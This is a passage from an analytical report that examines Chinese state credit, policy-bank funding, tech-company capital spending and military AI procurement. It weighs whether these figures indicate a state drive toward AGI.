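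The calculation depends heavily on the market rate. The average of 3.04 per cent includes many large, safe borrowers. A young AI developer without profits would pay more, if a bank lent to it at all. At a hypothetical market rate of 8 per cent, the saving over the five years would be about 30 million yuan, which is a substantial subsidy but less than a third of the loan.

OECD estimates also suggest a larger gap than the table does. DiPippo and colleagues report that the OECD compared companies' borrowing rates with market rates for similar borrowers and found an average gap of 3.2 percentage points in 2023 across all the countries it covered. Chinese companies saved more than 2 per cent of revenue this way, a larger share than in any other region. Cash subsidies to listed Chinese companies, in a different sample, never exceeded about 0.46 per cent of revenue. Cheap credit is therefore an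 important part of Chinese industrial policy as a whole.

### The technology relending programme

The central bank has raised the programme's quota three times, most recently on 29 September 2026. The table draws on the People's Bank of China's *PBOC to Increase Central Bank Lending Quota for Sci-Tech Innovation*, CGTN (2026), and Global Times' *China rolls out rate cut, mortgage subsidies in push for innovation-driven development*. The last column shows how much bank lending each quota could refinance at 60 per cent.

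| Date | Quota (billion yuan) | Relending rate | Loans the quota could refinance (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 500 | 1.75% | 833 |
| 2025 | 800 | 1.5% by the end of the year | 1,333 |
| January 2026 | 1,200 | 1.25% | 2,000 |
| September 2026 | 1,400 | 1.25% | 2,333 |

The central bank expanded its relending programme from 500 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan in two steps, the first of them in 2025. It tied that first step to a campaign to replace old equipment and let households trade in used goods. In May 2026 Global Times wrongly credited the whole increase to the state planning agency and dated it to "this year".

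The September 2026 increase in the technology quota looks like part of a general effort to revive borrowing, although the quota has nearly tripled since 2024, which could suggest a special priority for technology. The central bank raised the technology quota by 17 per cent that month, but it also raised its quota for private companies by 30 per cent and its quota for agriculture and small businesses by about 11 per cent. On the same day, it announced interest subsidies for first-time home buyers.

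Banks had made 1.5 trillion yuan of loans under the programme by the end of April 2026. In mid-November 2024, signed contracts had totalled about 400 billion yuan (AFPBB News, 2024). Banks could have claimed at most 60 per cent of the 1.5 trillion from the central bank, or 900 billion yuan, which was three-quarters of the quota at the time. Raising a quota that banks have not used up does not by itself produce new loans.

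Most of the 1.5 trillion yuan had little to do with research. About 1.3 trillion went to 8,250 projects to upgrade equipment, an average of roughly 160 million yuan each. Small and medium-sized technology companies borrowed 218.8 billion, and 21,000 of them were borrowing for the first time. Even if these first-time borrowers had received all of that money, they would have averaged about 10 million yuan each, not enough to buy one of those Nvidia servers.

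The programme did not cover AI until April 2026, when the central bank and two ministries extended equipment loans to 14 sectors, including greenhouse farming and shop facilities. According to GMT8 Press' *Three departments* (2026), the official notice emphasises loans to companies that buy AI equipment and software. This fits the AI+ plan to spread the technology, and the view that Beijing is pursuing broad industrial policy.

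The interest that borrowers save is a better measure of the programme than its quota. Bank rates that are 0.34 percentage points lower on 1.5 trillion yuan save borrowers about 5 billion yuan a year. If the treasury also paid 1.5 percentage points of the interest on all 1.3 trillion yuan of equipment loans, borrowers would save another 19.5 billion. The total of about 25 billion yuan would cover every industry, and AI's share is probably small.

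### Project capital from the policy banks

China's three policy banks are China Development Bank, the Export-Import Bank and the Agricultural Development Bank. DiPippo and colleagues write that these banks lend to large infrastructure and urban projects and play a limited role in everyday industrial finance. China Development Bank also supports chip makers through its stake in the Big Fund.

Since 2025 the policy banks have also been able to fund technology projects through "new policy-based financial instruments". These supply project capital for data centres, factories and other projects, much as local special-purpose bonds can. The central bank supports the policy banks with cheap credit secured against their assets, known as pledged supplementary lending (PSL). Outstanding PSL was 0.8 trillion yuan at the end of June 2026.

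The policy banks spent the first round of funding, 500 billion yuan, in under two months in late 2025. They had placed all of the second round, 800 billion yuan, by 28 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026).

| Policy bank, 2026 round | Amount placed (billion yuan) | Total cost of the projects (billion yuan) | The part that includes AI |
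|---|---|---|---|
| China Development Bank | 365 | 5,500 | 179 billion for AI, the digital economy, green development, biomedicine and consumption |
| Export-Import Bank | 120 | More than 1,700 | Nearly half, for emerging sectors such as the digital economy and AI |
| Agricultural Development Bank | 315 | About 4,390 | Nearly 200 billion for AI, the digital economy, low-altitude aviation, consumption and green development |

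Xinhua reports that "a large share" of the money went to AI and the digital economy. The categories in the last column total at most about 440 billion yuan, or 55 per cent of the round, but each mixes AI with something else, so readers can't tell whether AI received 300 billion yuan or 30 billion. The Agricultural Development Bank's part covers almost 2,000 projects at an average of about 100 million yuan each, which would buy five eight-chip Nvidia servers at October 2026 prices.

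The categories also change from year to year. By 17 October 2025 China Development Bank had put 37.5 per cent of its money into the digital economy, AI and consumption, according to etnet's *近3000億元「準財政」工具資金到位，向科技創新傾斜*. The figure for 2026 was 49 per cent, but the category then also included biomedicine and green development, so the share going to AI may not have risen. The Export-Import Bank's share for the digital economy and AI rose from more than 40 per cent in 2025, according to China Daily, to nearly half in 2026. This is better evidence of growth, though the increase is small.

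Independent evidence suggests that the first round mainly funded ordinary infrastructure. According to etnet, analysts at Industrial Securities, a Chinese brokerage, sampled projects from the round and found that energy made up 54 per cent of the sample's total investment. "New quality productive forces", the official term for advanced industry, made up 24 per cent, and AI would be only part of that. Some of the energy projects may later power data centres, but the sample does not show which.

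Both rounds coincided with weak demand. Factory activity was shrinking in October 2025, and economic growth slowed to 4.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the weakest in more than three years, according to Reuters' *China deploys first 2026 policy financing funds to spur investment* (2026). The first projects of the 2026 round were in battery manufacturing, nickel-chromium materials and transport. A government rushing to develop AGI might have put computing first, and would be unlikely to have waited until September to start.

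The best evidence of a special effort on computing is a change to pledged supplementary lending (PSL), through which the central bank funds the policy banks. On 29 September 2026 the central bank cut the PSL rate from 1.75 to 1.5 per cent and extended PSL to the Six Networks, the building programme that includes the national computing network. The policy banks can now use cheap central bank money to lend for state-run data centres, which makes the reported 2 trillion yuan plan easier to finance. But they can also use the money for water pipes, power lines and logistics, and the central bank did not announce how much each network would get.

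### Pledges and "technology loans"

State commercial banks also make AI pledges, the best known being Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan over five years. Part of that is equity, insurance and leasing, but treating it all as loans gives an upper limit on the interest subsidy. If the bank lent the full trillion and borrowers' interest rates fell by 1.84 percentage points, they would save 18.4 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) a year. Without the treasury's payment, they would save 3.4 billion yuan a year.

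Bank of China's pledge of 200 billion yuan a year may not require much extra lending either. Chinese banks had 44.1 trillion yuan of science and technology loans in June 2025, according to MNI's *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*, and the central bank reports growth of 12.6 per cent over the following year. That is an increase of about 5.6 trillion yuan, and a twentieth of it, 280 billion, would exceed the annual pledge. A large state bank could therefore keep such a promise mostly by relabelling loans, as Recorded Future warned.

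The 44.1 trillion yuan of technology loans equals about a third of China's annual economic output, so the category must include a lot of ordinary manufacturing. The relending programme had supported 614 billion yuan of lending by May 2025, less than 2 per cent of that total. According to GMT8 Press' *Central Bank* (2026), the central bank reported that technology loans made up 28.6 per cent of all new lending in 2025. A bank manager with a target for such loans will look for existing customers who fit the definition.

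Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies are a narrower category, but even these figures are hard to compare across years. China Banking News, which includes these loans in its survey of how China pays for AI, gives a total of 3.27 trillion yuan for the end of 2024. The central bank reported 3.6 trillion for the end of 2025 and growth of 19.8 per cent. The increase between the two totals is only 10 per cent, so the list of qualifying companies has probably changed.

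### From property to industry, and then a slowdown

Until the pandemic, most Chinese corporate loans went to services, infrastructure and property. DiPippo and colleagues show that manufacturing's share rose after 2020, when Beijing urged banks to support advanced industry and exports boomed. Property developers were also borrowing less, and banks needed other customers, so loan totals alone can't establish that the shift was a technology drive.

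DiPippo and colleagues think the surge in industrial loans is ending. They attribute this to falling profits after years of heavy investment, and to Beijing's campaign against destructive price competition between manufacturers. More recent figures show weak credit across the economy. Yuan loans grew 4.7 per cent in the year to October 2026, the slowest rate on record, and corporate loans shrank by 160 billion yuan in October, according to The Standard's *China's October new bank loans shrink for third time this year* (2026).

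Technology loans were still growing more than twice as fast as all loans in June 2026. The gap partly reflects favour for technology, but growth in total lending is a misleading benchmark. According to the central bank, total loan growth is lower because property companies and local financing vehicles are repaying large amounts of old debt, and local governments are replacing some of it with bonds. Other favoured sectors are a fairer comparison. In June, green loans were growing by 14.5 per cent and elderly care loans by 23.5 per cent, both faster than technology loans.

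Bank credit is also poorly suited to AGI research. DiPippo and colleagues find that it works best for expanding factories, modernising equipment and preserving jobs, and tends to favour established companies over new ones. Many commercially minded manufacturers pay for new investment out of profits and borrow little. A research laboratory that may earn nothing for ten years cannot easily promise to repay a loan in five. A government would more naturally support one with grants or by buying shares, so a lack of AI loans would be only slight evidence against an AGI drive.

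### What a single loan could show

A large policy loan to one model developer would be much more informative than any of these totals. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and steady income, as a Chinese banking scholar told MNI, and young technology companies usually have neither. If China Development Bank lent 20 billion yuan at 1.5 per cent, without security, to a developer with heavy losses, its motive could hardly be commercial, because no private bank would offer such a loan. By contrast, the national AI fund's purchase of shares in DeepSeek could have been commercial, since Tencent paid about the same price. If such a loan were ten times as likely under a crash programme as without one (another invented number), it would raise the earlier estimate of 10 per cent to about 53 per cent.

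Loans for data centres are harder to interpret. China Mobile can offer a bank security and steady income, so even a very large policy loan to it could be ordinary infrastructure lending. The loan would be evidence of an AGI drive only if a single laboratory had use of the chips.

The official totals for relending and the policy-based instruments do not list a loan to any model developer, but they list almost no borrowers, so this is weak evidence that no such loan exists. DiPippo and colleagues find it hard to judge whether relending in general reaches innovative companies or the banks' existing customers, because so little public data exists on individual loans.

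Company accounts are a more promising source, because listed chip makers, data-centre operators and AI developers have to report their debts and the interest they pay. A company that owes 10 billion yuan throughout a year and pays 150 million in interest is borrowing at 1.5 per cent, about half the national average. That rate would fit the policy of self-reliance in chips if the company were a profitable chip maker, but at a loss-making laboratory it would suggest that someone had told the bank to lend, even if the accounts did not name the bank. Zhipu has had to publish these figures since it listed in Hong Kong, but DeepSeek is unlisted and does not have to.

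## Capital spending by Chinese technology companies

Company accounts report capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Chinese technology companies now spend far more this way than the state's AI funds pay out. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had capex of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, while the national AI fund has 60 billion yuan for 13 years.

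Capital spending is a better guide to frontier training than a fund announcement because it records purchases a company has made, and much of it pays for computing power. Listed companies also publish it every quarter, although only their annual accounts get a full audit. Tencent, for example, describes its third-quarter figures as unaudited, though its auditor had reviewed them, which is a lighter check.

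### Plans and actual spending

The figures below are in billions of yuan, with dollar plans converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's accounts.

| Company | Plan | Spent, Q2 2026 | Spent, Q3 2026 | Q3 change on a year earlier | Q3 capex as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 380 over three years | 67.8 | 50.5 | +60% | 19% |
| Tencent | – | 52.8 | 81.4 | +527% | 39% |
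| Baidu | Faster investment in 2027, no sum given | 11.4 | 7.3 | +93% | 24% |
| ByteDance | Up to 470 ($70 billion) in 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | – | – |

The three listed companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined capital spending of about 139 billion yuan ($21 billion) in the third quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Alibaba's figures come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, Tencent's from The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), and Baidu's from etnet.

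Alibaba is spending faster than it planned. Its plan of 380 billion yuan over three years averages about 127 billion a year, and it spent 118 billion in the two quarters shown. In September it said it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts (GW) by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about 160 billion yuan up front, according to an estimate in Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*, so adding 10 GW would cost about four times the three-year plan. Two months after the September announcement, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its long-term targets.

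ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is unlisted, so its spending is known only through unnamed sources. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported the first increase in May. *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia's second-largest in 2026* (The Straits Times, 2026) later reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, a $70 billion budget would equal almost two years of profit, which helps explain why ByteDance arranged a loan of $29.6 billion.

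One widely cited total for the industry doesn't fit these figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend a combined $100 billion or so in 2026, up from more than $50 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in 2024, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). But the three listed companies spent about $40 billion in the second and third quarters alone, so either ByteDance will spend less than $60 billion this year or the SemiAnalysis total is too low.

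The four largest American spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, or about $181 billion a quarter. The three listed Chinese companies' third-quarter spending plus one-fourth of ByteDance's possible $70 billion comes to about $38 billion, roughly a fifth of the American sum. The comparison is rough because it mixes actual spending with two plans.

China's three state telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also report capex, but their totals include phone masts and fibre as well as computing. Bank of America's forecast for 2025 left at most 128 billion yuan of AI capex for the operators and special-purpose bonds combined, less than the three listed technology companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. The operators' spending is still relevant to judging the state's priorities because the state owns them and can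 tell them directly to build.

### What the totals leave out

Tencent's capital spending covers land use rights, office parks and intellectual property as well as servers and data centres, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). A company can use the same chips to train a new model or answer users' questions, or rent them to cloud customers, and it need not report how it divides them among these uses.

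Alibaba attributed its higher spending to more computing capacity, more expensive chip components, more general-purpose processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). None of these reasons is specifically about training. Higher component prices can raise capital spending without adding computing power, much as the CIA's estimate of Soviet spending doubled when the agency learned that weapons cost more than it had assumed.

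Alibaba's separately reported results for its AI laboratories and applications unit are a closer measure of the cost of pursuing frontier models. The unit lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to 饶. The loss was three times as large as a year earlier but smaller than the previous quarter's 13.9 billion. It includes the cost of running the Qwen chatbot for consumers, so it overstates the net cost of research.

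Capex mostly leaves out rented computing, and Tencent's cash flow suggests that the omitted spending can be large. Tencent's free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Without advance payments for computing, it would have been positive 16.9 billion, so those payments came to about 86 billion. am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍* puts Tencent's cash payments for capex at 65.1 billion. The advance payments reduced operating cash flow and were separate from the capex payments, which suggests that they were mainly for rented capacity. If so, Tencent paid more for rented computing than for capex, although some of the 86 billion will cover later quarters.

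ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centres, according to SemiAnalysis, so its landlords pay for the buildings and power equipment, which are a fairly small part of the total cost. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, has budgeted about 15 billion yuan for a 600-megawatt centre without chips, or 25 billion per gigawatt, compared with Ekonomim's figure of 160 billion per gigawatt for a complete centre. A company that rents the building but buys the chips would therefore still report most of the cost as capital spending, while a company that rents both would report almost none.

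Some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000 (1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers), so the threshold is about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

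The rule could change Chinese capex without any change in Chinese priorities. Companies that lose access to rented chips in Malaysia may buy more chips for use at home, which would raise their reported capex, or they may be unable to find replacements. Wu told analysts that Alibaba might cut its targets because new computing rules around the world would affect its data-centre plans. An analyst who saw such a cut but didn't know about the American rule might conclude that Beijing had lost interest in AI.

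In a July 2026 report cited by 聯合新聞網, Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. It also estimated that domestic chips require two to four times as much capital spending for the same computing power. If half of the Chinese money bought equipment at three times the usual cost, the $38 billion above would buy what $25 billion buys elsewhere, or about a seventh of the American quarterly figure.

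### The listed model developers

Zhipu and MiniMax, two model developers listed in Hong Kong, should be easier to analyze than Alibaba or Tencent because they have no shopping or games business to mix with their AI spending. Their listing documents must name their main shareholders, and they must publish audited accounts every year. Young developers tend to rent chips, so their computing costs are more likely to appear in those accounts as research expenses than as capex. Research spending is therefore a better measure than capex for companies like these.

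Zhipu's fundraising shows how small the state's known contribution can be. When state investors from Hangzhou bought shares in March 2025, the whole round was worth a little over $140 million. In September 2026, 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reported that Zhipu had begun raising $5 billion through shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. New shares reduce existing holders' percentages, so state investors would have to buy some to keep their influence. Zhipu's next list of major shareholders may show whether they did. They could buy for commercial reasons, but if a state fund bought most of an issue that other investors avoided, that would be good evidence of special support.

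DeepSeek publishes no such accounts, but Ekonomim reports that it is developing a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. At 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, the centre would cost slightly more than the 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds. The company cannot spend all its money on one site, so it will probably need a landlord, a lender or a partner that supplies some of the equipment. One of the state telecoms operators that now own shares in DeepSeek could be that partner.

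### How Beijing can steer company spending

The government's clearest influence is over which chips companies buy. Feng reports that ByteDance is giving a larger share of its 2026 budget to domestic chips, partly because Beijing has called for it and partly to reduce geopolitical risk. A company might make the same choice without official pressure, since Washington could cut off its foreign chips at any time. If Goldman's estimate is right, switching 10 billion yuan of purchases from imported to domestic chips would cost 20 to 40 billion for the same computing power. Such guidance can therefore raise capital spending considerably without adding computing power, and it serves self-reliance whether or not Beijing wants AGI.

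Cheap electricity makes it easier to switch to domestic chips. Goldman estimated that these deliver 10 to 30 per cent as much computing power per watt as imported ones, so the same work takes roughly three to ten times as much electricity. Ulanqab attracts data centres with fairly cheap renewable power and a cold climate that reduces cooling costs. ByteDance is in early talks with suppliers there about another 5 to 6 GW of capacity, which Ekonomim estimates would cost up to 960 billion yuan, with the first buildings due in early 2028. The city's natural advantages make it hard to tell how much of the low electricity price is due to state support. The city government also wants stricter checks on the water that new cloud projects use, which suggests that local concerns still have some influence.

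Small state shareholdings, such as the AI fund's stakes in DeepSeek and Kling, don't oblige a company to buy more chips. Tencent and Alibaba have multiplied their spending with money from their own businesses and investors, so a state shareholder would have little financial leverage over them.

Beijing's control over foreign investment mainly lets it block a company from selling shares to foreigners or moving abroad, not make the company build data centres. ByteDance's loan suggests that officials are not using this power to keep foreigners out of the company's expansion. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase coordinated the loan, and lenders offered more than $30 billion when ByteDance had first asked for $20 billion. The interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, compared with 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. Foreign lenders usually want to know how a borrower will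 repay them, so a company building for a secret national programme would be taking a risk by approaching them.

### Whether the companies move together

State direction should leave a recognisable pattern in company accounts. Several companies would raise their spending at about the same time, soon after an official instruction, and would keep raising it even when customer demand and profits did not justify it. Previously cautious companies would suddenly spend more freely.

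All three listed companies spent much more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and free cash flow was negative at all three. ByteDance also raised its budget. According to 凤凰网, its net profit margin fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2024 and about 16.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, mainly because of its investment in AI.

The timing fits an order from Beijing less well. Between the second and third quarters, Tencent's capital spending rose by 54 per cent, while Alibaba's fell by about 25 per cent and Baidu's by about 36 per cent. Tencent also accounts for about three-quarters of the three companies' increase over the year. An order to all three would be unlikely to affect one so much more than the others, though uneven chip deliveries could hide the effect of a common policy for a quarter or two.

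Baidu's decisions are the strongest evidence against state direction. DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上* reports that the company told analysts on its results call that capex would depend on customer demand and how quickly it recovered its money. It also said it would not blindly chase foundation models, the large general-purpose models that compete at the frontier. Baidu (2026) reported that its research spending fell by 7 per cent over the year to 4.8 billion yuan. It bought back $373 million of its own shares between January and mid-November and expects to declare its first dividend by the end of the year, if its board approves. If Beijing were pressing its technology companies to put AGI first, it would presumably object to one of the best-known giving cash to shareholders while cutting research.

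Alibaba's spending has an ordinary commercial explanation. Cloud revenue grew by 53 per cent, the cloud business's profit more than doubled, and sales of AI products have at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Wu expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years, but shareholders seem to doubt this forecast, since Alibaba's shares have fallen by about 40 per cent this year. The company sold $10 billion of new shares in August to pay for computing. Alibaba (2026) promised investors "disciplined investments" with a focus on returns. Wu expects free cash flow to become positive again in the second half of 2028, after spending peaks in 2027 and early 2028.

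Of these companies, Tencent comes closest to spending more than commercial motives would explain. Its capex was more than six times that of a year earlier while its adjusted profit fell by about 6 per cent, and *Tencent Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports that the company has moved from net cash to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan. Tencent says it needs the computing for its models, its cloud customers and WorkBuddy, an AI agent with more than 10 million daily users. Its cloud revenue grew by a healthy 35 per cent, though more slowly than Alibaba's. A company rushing to catch up after investing much less than its rivals would produce the same accounts, and nothing in them points to an official instruction.

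American technology companies are also raising their capital spending together, on a far larger scale and without an order from Washington. Competition alone would therefore produce rising capital spending across an industry. Like the creation of an AI fund, such a rise is nearly as likely without state direction as with it, so it should barely change an analyst's estimate.

Company capital spending is a good measure of how much computing China is building but a poor measure of what its leaders want. The lack of visible government direction does not reveal their motives either. Officials who wanted AGI could decide that orders were unnecessary because private companies were already spending 139 billion yuan a quarter, and officials who cared only about useful applications would be equally content to let the companies pay.

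A downturn would make it easier to tell these explanations apart than it is during the present boom. If cloud growth slowed and Alibaba and Tencent cut their budgets, as commercial companies would, the state operators China Mobile and China Telecom would face the same weak demand. If they still kept buying chips and offered them to one or two model developers at a loss, competition would no longer explain the spending. If they instead kept building for hospitals and city governments, that would fit the AI+ programme.

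## Government and military purchasing of AI

Tenders from Chinese ministries, cities, military units and state companies list the buyer and the product, and sometimes the price. They give outsiders more detail about what officials want AI to do than any fund or budget does.

### How analysts read tenders

The most developed studies come from CSET and cover the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. One of them, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), uses a five-step method.

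1. They collected 66,207 notices that the PLA and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020.
2. They picked out the contract awards. A request for bids shows what a unit wants, while an award shows what it has ordered. There were 21,086 awards, 18,354 of them public.
3. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "prediction" and "automatic". Words like these also catch ordinary machinery, so they used an AI assistant to help identify the relevant contracts.
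4. They read who was buying, what, from whom and for what use.
5. They counted 343 contracts related to AI, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

That 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts, not of their total value, so a public award for toilet seats counts as much as one for complete combat drones.

The result also depends on whose purchases count and what counts as AI. A separate CSET comparison of American and Chinese military purchases, covering the same eight months, found only 119 Chinese AI contracts. Part of the difference probably comes from which buyers were counted, since the PLA's service branches awarded only a fifth of the 18,354 contracts, and defence companies and military research institutes awarded most of the rest.

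CSET's newer studies are larger and rely more on language models to sort the documents. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same years. Both use a wider definition that includes virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data processing. The monthly number of AI awards rose from about 43 in 2020 to about 156 in the last eight months of 2024, but because the definition and the set of buyers both changed, it is impossible to say how much of that is real growth.

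Growth measured within the newer data is more reliable. Between May and December 2024 the PLA published 1,249 AI-related awards, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. Their total value rose only 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million. This is steady growth, without the sudden jump a crash programme might produce.

### What the notices leave out

Some notices in the 2020 collection were classified, so researchers could count them but learn little about their contents. The table uses the counts by Fedasiuk and colleagues.

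| Type of notice | Number | Confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (a unit states a need) | 5,620 | 52% |
| Request for bids | 10,691 | 30% |
| Award after bidding | 17,239 | 13% |
| Award to a single supplier without bidding | 3,847 | 8% |
| All notices, including other types | 66,207 | 25% |

The PLA was much more secretive about its needs than about its orders. The low figure for awards without bidding is not evidence of openness, because a unit that has already chosen its supplier has less reason to publish anything. The table also omits purchases that never produced a notice.

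McFaul and colleagues point out that completing a public military contract may give a company access to invitation-only or single-supplier work. The public record could therefore include a small trial but miss the large order that followed. More than a quarter of the awards they studied have no price, and some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing.

Probasco and colleagues write that the procurement requests they studied are no longer online. They do not cite individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check how the team classified a request. This adds to the wider loss of foreign access to Chinese records since 2021.

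They also suggest that the PLA publishes such detailed requests to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the public notices over-represent products that an ordinary company can deliver quickly. A secret programme to build a general AI system would probably not appear in them, so the lack of such a notice is only weak evidence that no programme exists.

### How much civilian government buys

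DiPippo and colleagues report that government purchasing in China peaked at 4.1 per cent of GDP in 2016 and fell to 2.5 per cent by 2024, probably because local governments had less money. The peak is partly due to a change in definition, since from 2016 the statistics included a slum-redevelopment programme and railway construction services. Total purchasing is also a poor guide to AI purchasing, because officials have been directing a larger share of a smaller budget towards sectors where China wants its own technology.

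The best-known estimate for AI alone is $5.6 billion a year, from a footnote by Beraja and colleagues. It covers government AI purchases "across applications", whereas their earlier research focused on facial recognition. The footnote does not specify the year, the method or whether the figure includes the armed forces. At 7 yuan to the dollar, the estimate equals about 1 per cent of the 3.5 trillion yuan that governments spent on purchases in 2022. It is also less than a third of the roughly $18 billion a year that guidance funds seem to have invested in AI firms in the decade to 2023.

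The official purchasing statistics leave out state-owned companies, which bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, almost eleven times as much as governments did. If they had also spent 1 per cent of this on AI, that would be about 380 billion yuan, more than the upper end of the earlier estimate for state research and fund investment combined. The true share is probably much lower, because these companies buy large amounts of fuel, steel and building work. But even 0.1 per cent would be 38 billion yuan, about as much as the estimate for governments. A count of ministry and city tenders could therefore miss half of the state's demand for AI.

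### What the armed forces buy

PLA contracts for AI are mostly small. The 2,090 awards with prices in the 2023–24 data total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Among suppliers that won at least two contracts, state-owned companies received $747,340 per contract on average, compared with $170,048 for companies that report no state ownership and $161,438 for universities and research institutes.

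If the awards without prices cost the same on average as the others, the two-year total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the official defence budget for 2024. In 2021, CSET thought it likely that the PLA was already spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, over four times as much. The published awards evidently cover only part of the total, though the two figures may also cover different kinds of spending. CSET judged that the American military was spending roughly the same amount as the PLA. If so, even the higher figure suggests a military keeping pace with its main rival rather than an exceptional national effort.

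The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won the most contracts, with 90. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, 243 had no declared state ownership, though many of them almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. Among these 243, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation. It is a former subsidiary of iFlytek, in which the national AI fund has a stake, and iFlytek executives still ultimately own it.

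The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which Hannas and his co-authors place at the centre of one of China's main AGI research blocs, won five military contracts. One was for algorithms to process audio, and another was for AI that detects unusual magnetic signals, probably for military sensors. An analyst could not tell from these contracts alone that the institute was working on general AI.

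The requests in the newer study are similarly specific. PLA units wanted software to track ships, recognise submarines from sonar, translate Ukrainian documents, identify people wearing masks, and make and detect deepfakes. Budgets were generally small, and deadlines were often three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and interpret many purchases as prototypes or trials. Many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which would exclude some of the newest AI developers.

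A few units wanted broader systems. One request was for a single system that would coordinate general and specialised models and draw on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Others were for help with strategic decisions or forecasts of political events. These systems still had defined military purposes, so the requests suggest interest in using general-purpose models as components more than a plan to build AGI.

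### Language models and chips

By 2025 PLA units were naming particular language models in their tenders. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, practising cyberattacks and producing propaganda.

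The PLA's purchases of systems that use DeepSeek's models are evidence of demand for general models, since one model now does work for which the PLA might earlier have bought several tools. But these purchases may bring DeepSeek no income. Anyone can download its models, so a contractor can install one on a military server and keep the whole fee. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore does not show that the armed forces are paying for the company's research.

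The requests for chips are more worrying for American officials, but the published examples are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model infrared and electromagnetic characteristics using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Five hundred requests for 16 chips each would total 8,000 chips, fewer than in any one of China's 42 clusters of 10,000 chips. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter export controls, and their examples support the claim that American chips help the PLA. They acknowledge that the documents cannot establish how much the chips help, and they believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models.

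### The American comparison

American military purchases of AI in 2020 looked much like Chinese ones. CSET's comparison found 300 American contracts among 249 suppliers and 119 Chinese contracts among 102 suppliers, or about 1.2 contracts per supplier in both countries. Both armed forces concentrated on autonomous vehicles and intelligence gathering, though universities won 14 per cent of the Chinese contracts and only 3 per cent of the American ones. A wide spread of small contracts seems normal for military AI, so it does not help distinguish broad industrial policy from a drive for AGI.

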